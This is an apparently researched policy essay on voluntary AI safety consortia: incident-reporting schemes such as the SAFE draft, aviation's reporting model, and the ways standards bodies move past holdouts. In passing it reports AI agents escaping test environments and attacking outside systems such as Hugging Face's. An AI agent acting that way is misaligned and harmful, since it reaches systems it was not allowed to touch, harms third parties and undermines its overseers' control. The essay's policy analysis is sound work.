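NIST eventually counted more than 280 members in the AI Safety Institute Consortium. They signed research agreements with NIST and joined working groups on subjects such as capability evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. When the Frontier Model Forum joined, it said it hoped to learn from leaders across the field, which a company can do without accepting anyone else's test.

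NIST published guidance under its own name. It issued draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and revised them in January 2025 after public comment. The consortium's 280 member organisations could advise NIST but had no veto over what it published, so they did not have to agree on a text. But joining didn't oblige them to follow the guidance, and it's hard to say how much they contributed, since outsiders could also comment on the drafts.

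The consortium depended heavily on the government that had convened it. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By 2026 the centre was testing some developers' models itself, but the consortium had not given developers a common test they had to use.

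MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for benchmarks of computing speed, released a common test called AILuminate in December 2024. A group that included people from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several universities developed it. The benchmark gives a chat model prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and automated evaluators judge the answers. MLCommons kept about 12,000 prompts secret for official tests and made others available for practice.

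AILuminate grades each model on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the grades depend on how a model compares with reference models. A model earns a "good", for instance, if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference models. No model earned an "excellent" at launch.

These broad grades may have made agreement easier, because close competitors often receive the same one. A bad grade also doesn't require a developer to delay its product. MLCommons has since added a French version and an early test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But AILuminate examines what a chat model writes. It doesn't test whether an agent stays within the systems it has permission to use, and the incidents of summer 2026 happened because agents went beyond those systems.

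### The Forum's agreement and the SAFE draft

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers flaws in frontier models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum has not published how many reports its members exchange, so outsiders cannot tell whether this small group shares freely.

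The Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE draft invites a much wider range of members. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists model developers, companies that use AI, customers, security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and suppliers of cloud services and tools. Government agencies could take part as observers but would have no control.

A SAFE member would have to report it if its AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, or breached confidential information. It would also have to report an agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorised. Axios quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer whose agent attacked a real system would therefore have to report it even if the developer thought the target was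 a simulation.

The draft sets these deadlines, according to Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
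| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

Members would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. Reviewers could check whether a cloud, testing or data supplier had undermined a safeguard that the developer relied on. In a broad exchange that supplier may well be a member too, so a report could embarrass more than one company. SAFE would then publish advice, such as to block an agent's internet access by default or to stop the agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain.

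The two schemes protect different people. Under the Forum's agreement, one developer can warn another about an attack it has seen, but Hugging Face, the victim in July, had not signed it. SAFE would require members to warn anyone their agents had harmed, which only works if the companies whose agents cause harm have joined. If OpenAI had not joined, a hundred potential victims could sign up and none of them would hear sooner about an attack by its agents.

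### How more members reveal more patterns

The best argument for a large reporting scheme is that a failure may look like bad luck until somebody else reports the same one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, security researcher Jeremiah Fowler says more contributors make it easier to identify new attack patterns and common weaknesses.

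Suppose a fault has a 2 per cent chance of affecting each company in a year, independently of the others, and an exchange recognises the fault once two members have reported it. With six members that report everything, the exchange has about a 0.6 per cent chance of recognising it within a year. With 120 such members, the chance is 69 per cent. But if only a quarter of the affected companies in the larger exchange report the fault, the chance falls to 12 per cent, about the same as for 30 members that report everything.

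Members' experience with agents also matters. If each of the 120 members had one reportable event every two years, and each of three absent frontier developers had 20 a year, the three developers would have as many events to report as all 120 members together. These numbers are invented, but a company that constantly tests powerful agents will probably have more to report than one that uses a few for customer service.

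### Why a company might read and not report

An incident report mostly benefits companies other than the one that writes it. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled the economics of firms sharing security information. Sharing can benefit every firm by lowering the cost of reaching a given level of security. But without some incentive to contribute, each firm prefers to use the others' information and withhold its own, and if they all do this, the benefits disappear. The temptation exists even between two firms, so keeping a group small doesn't remove it.

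A larger group can make each incident report more valuable while also making companies more tempted to withhold it. Suppose a report costs $50,000 to prepare and saves every other member $20,000. Each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, and a leak costs the company that filed it $2 million.

| Members | Value of one report to the others | Expected cost to the company that files it |
|---|---|---|
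| 6 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| 24 | $460,000 | $95,000 |
| 120 | $2,380,000 | $274,000 |

Whatever the group's size, the group gains from the report and the company that files it loses, and both the gain and the loss are greatest in the largest group. There, the 119 other members could cover the company's cost for about $2,300 each, compared with $12,000 each in the group of six, perhaps by lowering the dues of members that report. Somebody would still have to organise this and make sure that members didn't file trivial reports to earn the discount.

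The cost rises with membership here only because every member receives the report. If ten analysts at the exchange read it instead and are just as likely to leak it, the expected cost is about $70,000 however many members there are. The SAFE draft is more like this second case, since the confidential report goes to the exchange. But the reporting member would normally have to publish a preliminary report within 30 days, so competitors would learn much of what happened anyway.

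Publication also weakens the reason to join, because a company outside SAFE could use the published reports and advice without reporting anything itself. The exchange could reserve its most detailed findings for members that contribute, but it might struggle to tell a member that hides incidents from one that has none. Three close competitors may find this easier to judge because each knows roughly what the others are testing. The planned Standards Authority might have this advantage if it writes reporting rules for its three founders.

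### The companies missing from the alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance grew threefold to fivefold within about a week, passing 120 members. It had roughly two dozen founding members according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), or 37 according to The Next Web. The newcomers included Visa and Amazon, which had signed the Forum's agreement, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not join.

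Anthropic's objection seems to concern the alliance's politics more than incident reports. According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, Amodei stayed out because he worried that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that the alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A company that joined the alliance to report incidents might appear to endorse that view.

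This explanation fits OpenAI and Google less well. Over the weekend before the alliance launched, both added their names to the July letter supporting open-weight models, apparently after Constantin had noted their absence. They may be waiting for approval, may distrust an initiative that NVIDIA started, or may not want the duty to report.

All three companies did join Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, alongside NVIDIA, Microsoft and about fifteen others. Its members find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software, and keep them confidential until they can be disclosed responsibly. So the three companies are willing to share security information in a body that includes NVIDIA. But a company reveals much less about itself by reporting a flaw in somebody else's software than by reporting an attack by its own agent.

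### What aviation offers that SAFE lacks

SAFE's supporters take aviation as their model. The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the software surrounding an agent can act as its "flight recorder". In aviation, these are separate systems. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily send NASA their own accounts of mistakes and near misses. Flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who have legal powers to obtain the data. SAFE would ask volunteers for evidence as detailed as a flight recorder's.

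The aviation scheme protects people who report in two ways. NASA removes names before a report enters its database, and TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* claims that nobody's identity has ever leaked. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, subject to a few other conditions.

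The aviation regulator first ran a reporting scheme itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA, which had no power over their licences, took over the following year. NVIDIA made a partly similar change when it transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026. Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* describes the foundation as a neutral home where competitors can work together. But a neutral host can't promise that a regulator won't act on a report, and SAFE has no formal safe harbour (legal protection for those who disclose). According to TinyFish, regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights under the draft, so someone suing a member might obtain the evidence it had preserved.

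Removing names from incident reports may protect an AI developer less than it protects a pilot. A report about an agent with unusual abilities could have come from only a few companies. Adding more frontier developers to the consortium would make the source harder to guess, while adding a hundred banks would not.

Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but the companies already in the alliance are the ones least likely to object. The alliance is relying on the habit of sharing threat intelligence in cybersecurity. That habit may not carry over, because a company can warn others about a criminal's methods without admitting a fault of its own, which reporting an AI incident might require.

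Broad immunity would be a poor solution because it could leave victims such as Hugging Face without compensation. Aviation's immunity is narrower, since it excludes accidents and doesn't stop private lawsuits. A similar rule for AI could protect reports of near misses, where nobody was harmed. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Only a government could grant this protection, however many members the alliance has.

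More than 400 scientists proposed a stricter scheme in October 2026, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. They want developers to report every security incident involving a containment failure to an international body, which would eventually publish the reports. Compulsory reporting would deal with free-riding more directly than a voluntary exchange can, if the body could detect companies that stayed silent.

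### Whether reporting grows with membership

SAFE was still a request for comments on the Open Secure AI Alliance website in early September. The alliance kept growing, and the software company GitLab announced that it had joined in a post published on 19 October, *Building AI security in the open* (2026). The post discusses open tools at length but doesn't mention SAFE. No one has publicly announced that the exchange has adopted a final text or received its first report.

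When someone at a conference in October asked whether members would share information with rivals, Weatherford said the alliance's success depended on its members and pointed to how many it had, Tech.eu reported. But a membership count doesn't show whether anyone shares. Suppose an exchange grows from 40 members to 120 while reports rise from 80 a year to 120. Total reports have increased by half, but the average member now files one a year instead of two.

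That fall could have two causes. If the original 40 members still file 80 reports and the 80 newcomers file 40, growth hasn't discouraged the original members, and the newcomers report less. If the original members now file only 40, they may have become more cautious as the audience grew. The exchange should therefore publish separate figures for each group of members that joined at the same time, as well as an overall average.

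It should also measure reports relative to how much work agents do. Otherwise, a report from a bank with a dozen agents would count the same as one from a laboratory with thousands. According to NVIDIA, Uber's monitoring system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, so some companies already record the necessary figures.

These figures would be of little use if members disagreed about what to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own definition includes near misses. As with a shared test, each company that adopts a shared definition makes the figures easier to compare. Broad membership therefore helps here without exposing anyone's secrets.

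The ratio of reported near misses to harmful incidents would help show how candid members are. A company may have to admit an attack that the victim has noticed, but it can usually keep a near miss to itself. If the ratio fell as the exchange grew, members might be withholding reports, although better safeguards could also change it.

To measure time to notification, the exchange would need three dates: when the incident began, when the member discovered it, and when the affected organisation heard about it. A company that took three months to notice an attack and one day to report it would look prompt if the exchange counted only from discovery. The exchange should compare these delays before and after it admits new members. It should also include incidents that it first heard about from the victim, because otherwise the average would leave out companies that never reported.

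## Ways to proceed without a holdout

A consortium that fails to persuade a member can let a chair judge the objection, lower the number of votes needed, keep talking, let companies sign only part of the text or skip a stage of the procedure. A government can also threaten to write its own rule. Standards bodies and the European Union have tried versions of all six. Three of the cases come from internet, wireless and web standards, so applying them to AI consortia is an inference.

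### Rough consensus at the IETF

At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a chair who wants to proceed over an objection first has to decide whether the group has answered it. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), published as RFC 7282, explains how to do this. It describes principles and doesn't bind chairs.

Resnick imagines a working group choosing between two data formats. The chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, and several people object. The chair asks the same about format B, more people object, and the group appears to be deadlocked. Resnick would have the chair ask instead, "Can anyone not live with choice A?" People who merely prefer B are then more likely to stay quiet, and anyone who does object has to give a reason. What happens next depends on how the group deals with that reason:

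- If the group finds the objection valid, it changes the draft.
- If the objector concludes that the problem is only a matter of taste, the group has consensus.
- If the objector still insists, but the group has examined the problem and decided that fixing it isn't worth the cost, the chair can declare rough consensus.
- If nobody has answered the objection, there is no consensus, however many people support the draft.

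The chair must also check that the result meets the work's technical requirements and explain to the objector why the group isn't making the change. The objector can appeal.

The IETF doesn't count votes, partly because it has no formal members and so no way to say who could vote. Counting would also reward whoever recruited the most supporters. In another of Resnick's imagined cases, five experts want to keep a well-tested algorithm, and a sixth prefers one that runs especially well on his own hardware. He loses the argument and gets 100 people, mostly colleagues, to post messages supporting him. If the chair asks each of them for new information and none has any, the chair can declare rough consensus with five people in favour and 100 against. Conversely, if 100 people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network, the protocol can't go ahead until somebody answers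 the warning.

Resnick also rejects deals in which two members each stop objecting to the other's flawed proposal, since the group then adopts both flaws. AI companies might find this restriction hard to accept. Simcoe suggested that companies reach agreement partly by trading concessions across standards, so a chair who refused such deals could remove one of the ways they settle disputes.

The cases in RFC 7282 are hypothetical, but its own publication is a real example. In October, Hardie (2013) recommended against publishing the draft and urged Resnick to keep working on it. The IETF published it eight months later as the consensus of its community, and the text doesn't record whether Hardie had changed his mind. The method can be slow. IETF standards took just over two years on average in Simcoe's data, though the decision rule may not be the reason. The IETF also doesn't always follow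 its own method. Resnick wrote the text because he thought chairs were increasingly letting majorities win without considering the minority's concerns.

An AI consortium could use the same test on the SAFE draft's deadline of four business days for a first incident report. Suppose a member objects that it needs more than four days to establish what happened. The others might answer that the first report can be brief and the member can correct it later. If the member still objects but has no further argument, the chair can proceed. If the member instead warns that early reports would reveal flaws before anyone could repair them, and nobody has a reply, the chair can't proceed even with 119 supporters.

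The consortium would have to decide in advance whether a cost to a single company counts as a valid objection. It would also need a chair whom rivals trusted to judge such objections, and that person may be harder to find among AI developers than among engineers discussing a data format.

### A supermajority and the ultra-wideband deadlock

A supermajority rule requires no such judgement, but a large enough minority can still block a decision. The IEEE, the engineering organisation behind the Wi-Fi standards, set up task group 802.15.3a under a project request of January 2003. The group was to write a standard for ultra-wideband, a short-range wireless technology meant to carry up to 480 megabits per second. A proposal needed 75 per cent of the vote. According to eWeek, the WiMedia group, led by Intel, backed one design, while the chip company Freescale and its UWB Forum backed another.

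*Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (RCR Wireless News, 2006) reported that neither design reached 75 per cent. On 19 January 2006 the group voted to disband, with 94.7 per cent in favour. Microwave Journal remarked that this was probably the group's only consensus in at least two years.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Microwave Journal wrote that neither camp would compromise, even after the company Pulse~LINK offered a solution that would support both designs. Heile (2006), who chaired the parent working group, wrote in an email that one alliance had been willing to go ahead with a joint proposal, but the other refused and had enough votes to block it. He added that it was probably too early to write any ultra-wideband standard, but said this had not affected the decision.

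Under a 75 per cent rule, any camp with more than a quarter of the votes can block any proposal. If the camps had split 60 to 40, neither design would have passed under a two-thirds rule either. A simple-majority rule would have produced a winner, but the losers could still have sold their own design. WiMedia had already taken its design to another standards organisation the previous August. After the group disbanded, both camps took their products to market, and neither design became a common way for consumer devices to exchange data.

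The voting threshold alone didn't cause the deadlock. At the same IEEE meeting, the group working on the 802.11n version of Wi-Fi unanimously agreed on a compromise draft, according to Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006). An Intel-led alliance had held up that draft for two months, frustrating many outside it. Intel also led an alliance in the deadlocked dispute.

In a small group, a supermajority rule may allow few holdouts to be overruled, or none. Under a three-quarters rule, the three companies preparing the Standards Authority would need all three votes, since three quarters of three is 2.25. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would need five votes, so they could overrule one holdout but not two.

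Leaving the dispute to the market is also a poor fallback for safety rules. Customers can choose between two wireless chips, but an escaped AI agent may harm people who never bought anything from its developer.

### Continued talks about Do Not Track

When neither side can outvote the other, a consortium can keep looking for a text that both will accept. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, did this with Do Not Track, a signal that a browser sends to ask websites not to track its user. In September 2011 it set up a working group that included advertisers, privacy advocates and browser makers to define the signal and how websites should respond. Websites were free to ignore the signal.

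Two years later the members still couldn't agree. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate, resigned in July 2013. In his resignation email, quoted in AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To ‘Do Not Track’ Working Group*, he complained that the group had no credible timetable, no definitive base text and no clear rules on amendments. AdExchanger reported that the Digital Advertising Alliance left that September, calling the group "a forum that has failed", and turned to its own opt-out programme. One of the co-chairs had also left for a government appointment.

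The W3C then polled the remaining members. Privacy advocates and advertisers both wanted the talks to end, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates, Online Advertisers Want Online Tracking Talks To End*, but Microsoft wanted to continue. Two of the three co-chairs preferred to finish a basic tool and leave the other disputes for later. The group continued for more than five years and specified the signal. The W3C closed it on 17 January 2019 because browsers, advertisers and other companies showed too little sign of supporting the result. Apple removed the signal from its Safari browser the following month (University of Oxford, 2020).

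According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the advertisers said they wouldn't honour a Do Not Track signal unless the user had chosen to send it. This was a reasonable objection, because if a browser sends the signal by default, a website can't tell whether the user cares. But the group could have settled that question and still failed, because advertisers could keep tracking people while the talks continued. In an explanation quoted by Secure Privacy, which sells consent management software, Arvind Narayanan, a researcher who took part, later argued that Do Not Track could have worked only if failure had been worse for the industry than a deal with privacy advocates.

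Some people expected the government to make that threat. The Federal Trade Commission had urged the industry to finish the work, and Senator Jay Rockefeller had introduced a bill, but Congress never passed it. California later required many businesses to honour a similar signal, Global Privacy Control. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case with the state's attorney general, partly over its failure to honour the signal. Legal penalties could therefore make companies respond to a browser signal.

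Continued talks make most sense when delay hurts every side, or when members are still learning things that could change their minds. An AI consortium could limit the delay by fixing a base text, a deadline for amendments and an end date for the talks. It could also list the open objections after each meeting. If the list has not changed after three meetings, a fourth is unlikely to help.

### Signing part of the EU's Code of Practice

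Companies that can't agree on a whole text may still accept part of it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are meant for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The safety and security chapter is for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. Companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code.

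The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outlook Business (2025) reported that Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Meta did not sign any chapter, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025). MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out that Meta refused even after the Commission had confirmed that companies could opt out of individual chapters.

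So the option of signing in part brought xAI into the chapter that matters most for severe risks, but it didn't bring in Meta.

#### What non-signatories must still do

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that non-signatories must demonstrate compliance by other means. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack, according to Nemko, a certification firm.

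The Act exempts models with a genuinely open licence from some of the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, though it published no benchmarks. Meta hadn't said whether it would publish the model's weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026).

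Meta loses some influence by staying out. The signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the taskforce discussed how developers should monitor models after release. The AI Office also restricted marginal-risk clauses to exceptional circumstances, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Such clauses typically count only the danger a model adds to what is already available, so a developer could excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a careless competitor.

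#### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that fails to comply with a request for information can be fined up to 1 per cent or €7.5 million, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

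The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients of the safety requests, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta received one.

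OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under the most visible pressure, had both signed the whole Code. In October the Commission asked them about their agents' attacks on other organisations, and on 6 November it sent further questions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

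The Act may not cover these incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

A voluntary consortium could copy the Code's separate chapters, but it would not have the law behind them. SAFE might let a company promise to warn victims while refusing to publish a report within 30 days. That would be better than losing the company, but companies would be tempted to commit only to what they already do. The consortium should therefore choose a few duties, such as warning victims, that every signatory has to accept.

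### A shorter procedure at CEN and CENELEC

Some holdouts lack the votes to defeat a draft and rely on procedure to delay it, so removing a stage gives them fewer chances to do so. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, were writing standards meant to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. Their drafts normally go to national standards bodies, which comment and vote on them in an enquiry. After the committee revises a draft, these bodies may vote again on the final text.

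The drafts were badly delayed, so in October 2025 the two organisations adopted exceptional measures. A draft that won the enquiry vote could be published without a final vote, and small groups of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. Critics complained that the measures weakened consensus.

Their criticism was reasonable, because the committee can change a draft in response to comments, and a national body that approved the earlier version would have no vote on the result. A small drafting group also has more influence over the wording than the committee's other members, who see the text later. But the measures still gave the national bodies one vote, and the experts came from the committee that had been doing the work.

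The more often the final vote catches mistakes, the more protection it gives. If each vote had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a serious flaw, independently of the other, the flaw would go undetected a quarter of the time with two votes and half the time with one. If the final vote almost never exposed anything new, skipping it would add little risk.

The EU then postponed the rules that the standards were supposed to support. Most high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and safety components in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the delay was meant to give the standards time to appear. The Commission proposed the delay only a month after the two organisations adopted their measures, so it doesn't show that the faster procedure failed. But the delay did weaken the case for hurrying, so a consortium that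 skips a vote to meet a deadline should restore the vote if the deadline is postponed.

### An outside authority that sets a default

None of these methods gives a company much reason to agree if it would rather have no rule. An outside authority can give it one by announcing what rule will apply if the talks fail.

Under the AI Act, the Commission could write common rules itself if the Code of Practice wasn't ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged it inadequate. The drafters missed their original target of 2 May but finished about three weeks before the August deadline, and the Commission never needed the power. The threat may have helped, but independent experts controlled the text, so companies couldn't have blocked it just by refusing to approve it.

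#### The case for a default

Suppose a developer rates its position at 10 with no rule on outside testing, at 6 under a consortium's 30-day rule and at 3 under a 60-day rule that the government has threatened. If the developer refuses the 30 days, the government imposes its own rule with probability $p$. Refusing is then worth

$$10(1-p) + 3p = 10 - 7p.$$

The developer does better by accepting the 30 days only if $p$ is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A government that probably won't act therefore doesn't change the developer's choice, which fits what happened with Do Not Track.

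The default also has to be strict enough to give the developer a reason to agree. If the government threatened a rule of only ten days, which the developer rated at 8, refusing would always beat accepting the 30-day compromise. But if the default is strict, a member that favours 60 days might reject the compromise and wait for the government's rule.

Critics of self-regulation doubt that companies will restrain themselves without this kind of pressure. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Researchers, members of the European Parliament and several campaign groups argue in an open letter that even under the AI Act, the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations itself (summarised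 in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). INPO's record is also better evidence for a strong regulator than against one, since INPO was backed by a regulator that could shut a plant down.

An authority can also impose a rule on a company that has made no proposal and wants no rule, which the neutral tie-breaker in Farrell and Simcoe's model cannot do.

#### The case against it

The authority may serve the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Toner and McCauley, who wanted more government involvement, also warned that rules could protect early leaders from competition. A default would give companies one obvious target for lobbying. In the American talks of 2026, the White House asked for consensus but published no default, and the executives who disliked the plan could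 appeal directly to the president.

A government may also be slow. In the four months after its powers took effect, the Commission publicly confirmed only requests for information. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications for high-risk systems if the standards don't arrive, but the EU chose to postpone the deadline instead. Some of this delay protects companies from arbitrary decisions, so a faster authority would not necessarily be better.

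Officials may not know enough to write a good rule either. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. That also weakens the case for letting the companies write the rules.

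These objections are mostly reasons to design the default carefully. Officials could publish it before the talks begin, with their reasons and a date for reviewing it, and let companies challenge it in court. Independent experts could draft it, as they drafted the Code. The default should also be simple enough for officials to enforce with the information they have. For example, a duty to warn victims within 72 hours would be easier to check than a duty to test models thoroughly.

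### Choosing between the six

The table compares the six devices. Each entry is a judgement based on one main case, and some of those cases would have turned out differently with other members.

| Device | Speed | Strictness | Coverage | A dissenter who is right | Holdout it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough consensus | Often slow | Can stay high | Participants willing to comply | Can stop the draft with one unanswered objection | Inside |
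| Supermajority | Fast without a large opposing bloc | As high as the required share will accept | Members that stay after losing | Loses without enough allies | Inside |
| Continued talks | Slowest | Likely to fall as members compromise | Wide only if the talks succeed | Has time to persuade others | Inside |
| Partial signature | Fast once the text exists | High in some parts, absent in others | Wide but uneven | Can refuse the faulty part | Outside |
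| Shorter procedure | Saves one stage | Much the same as before | Unchanged | Has fewer chances to correct an error | Inside |
| Outside authority | Fast only if the default is ready | Depends on the default | Can include non-members | Needs a hearing and a right of appeal | Either |

A member that is holding out can leave the consortium and continue to hold out from outside, as the Digital Advertising Alliance did. Overruling a member therefore works best when that member would lose something by leaving, such as access to other members' incident reports. If members can leave without losing anything, separate chapters may keep more of them than a vote would.

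When the holdout is not a member, a consortium can let it sign part of the agreement, make membership more attractive or ask a government to act. Changing the voting rule won't help, because a vote binds only members.

In the Open Secure AI Alliance, a chair could first seek rough consensus for a fixed period, such as six months. If a member still objected, a two-thirds vote could settle the matter once the chair had published the objection and the group's answer. Large companies and the members that depend on them might still vote as a bloc, but only after giving their reasons.

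The same record could help a dissenter who turned out to be right. Suppose a company predicts that reports due within four days will leak before developers can repair the flaws, and the other members outvote it. The alliance could adopt the four-day deadline for one year and count the leaks. If the count exceeded an agreed number, the deadline would lapse unless two thirds of the members voted to renew it.
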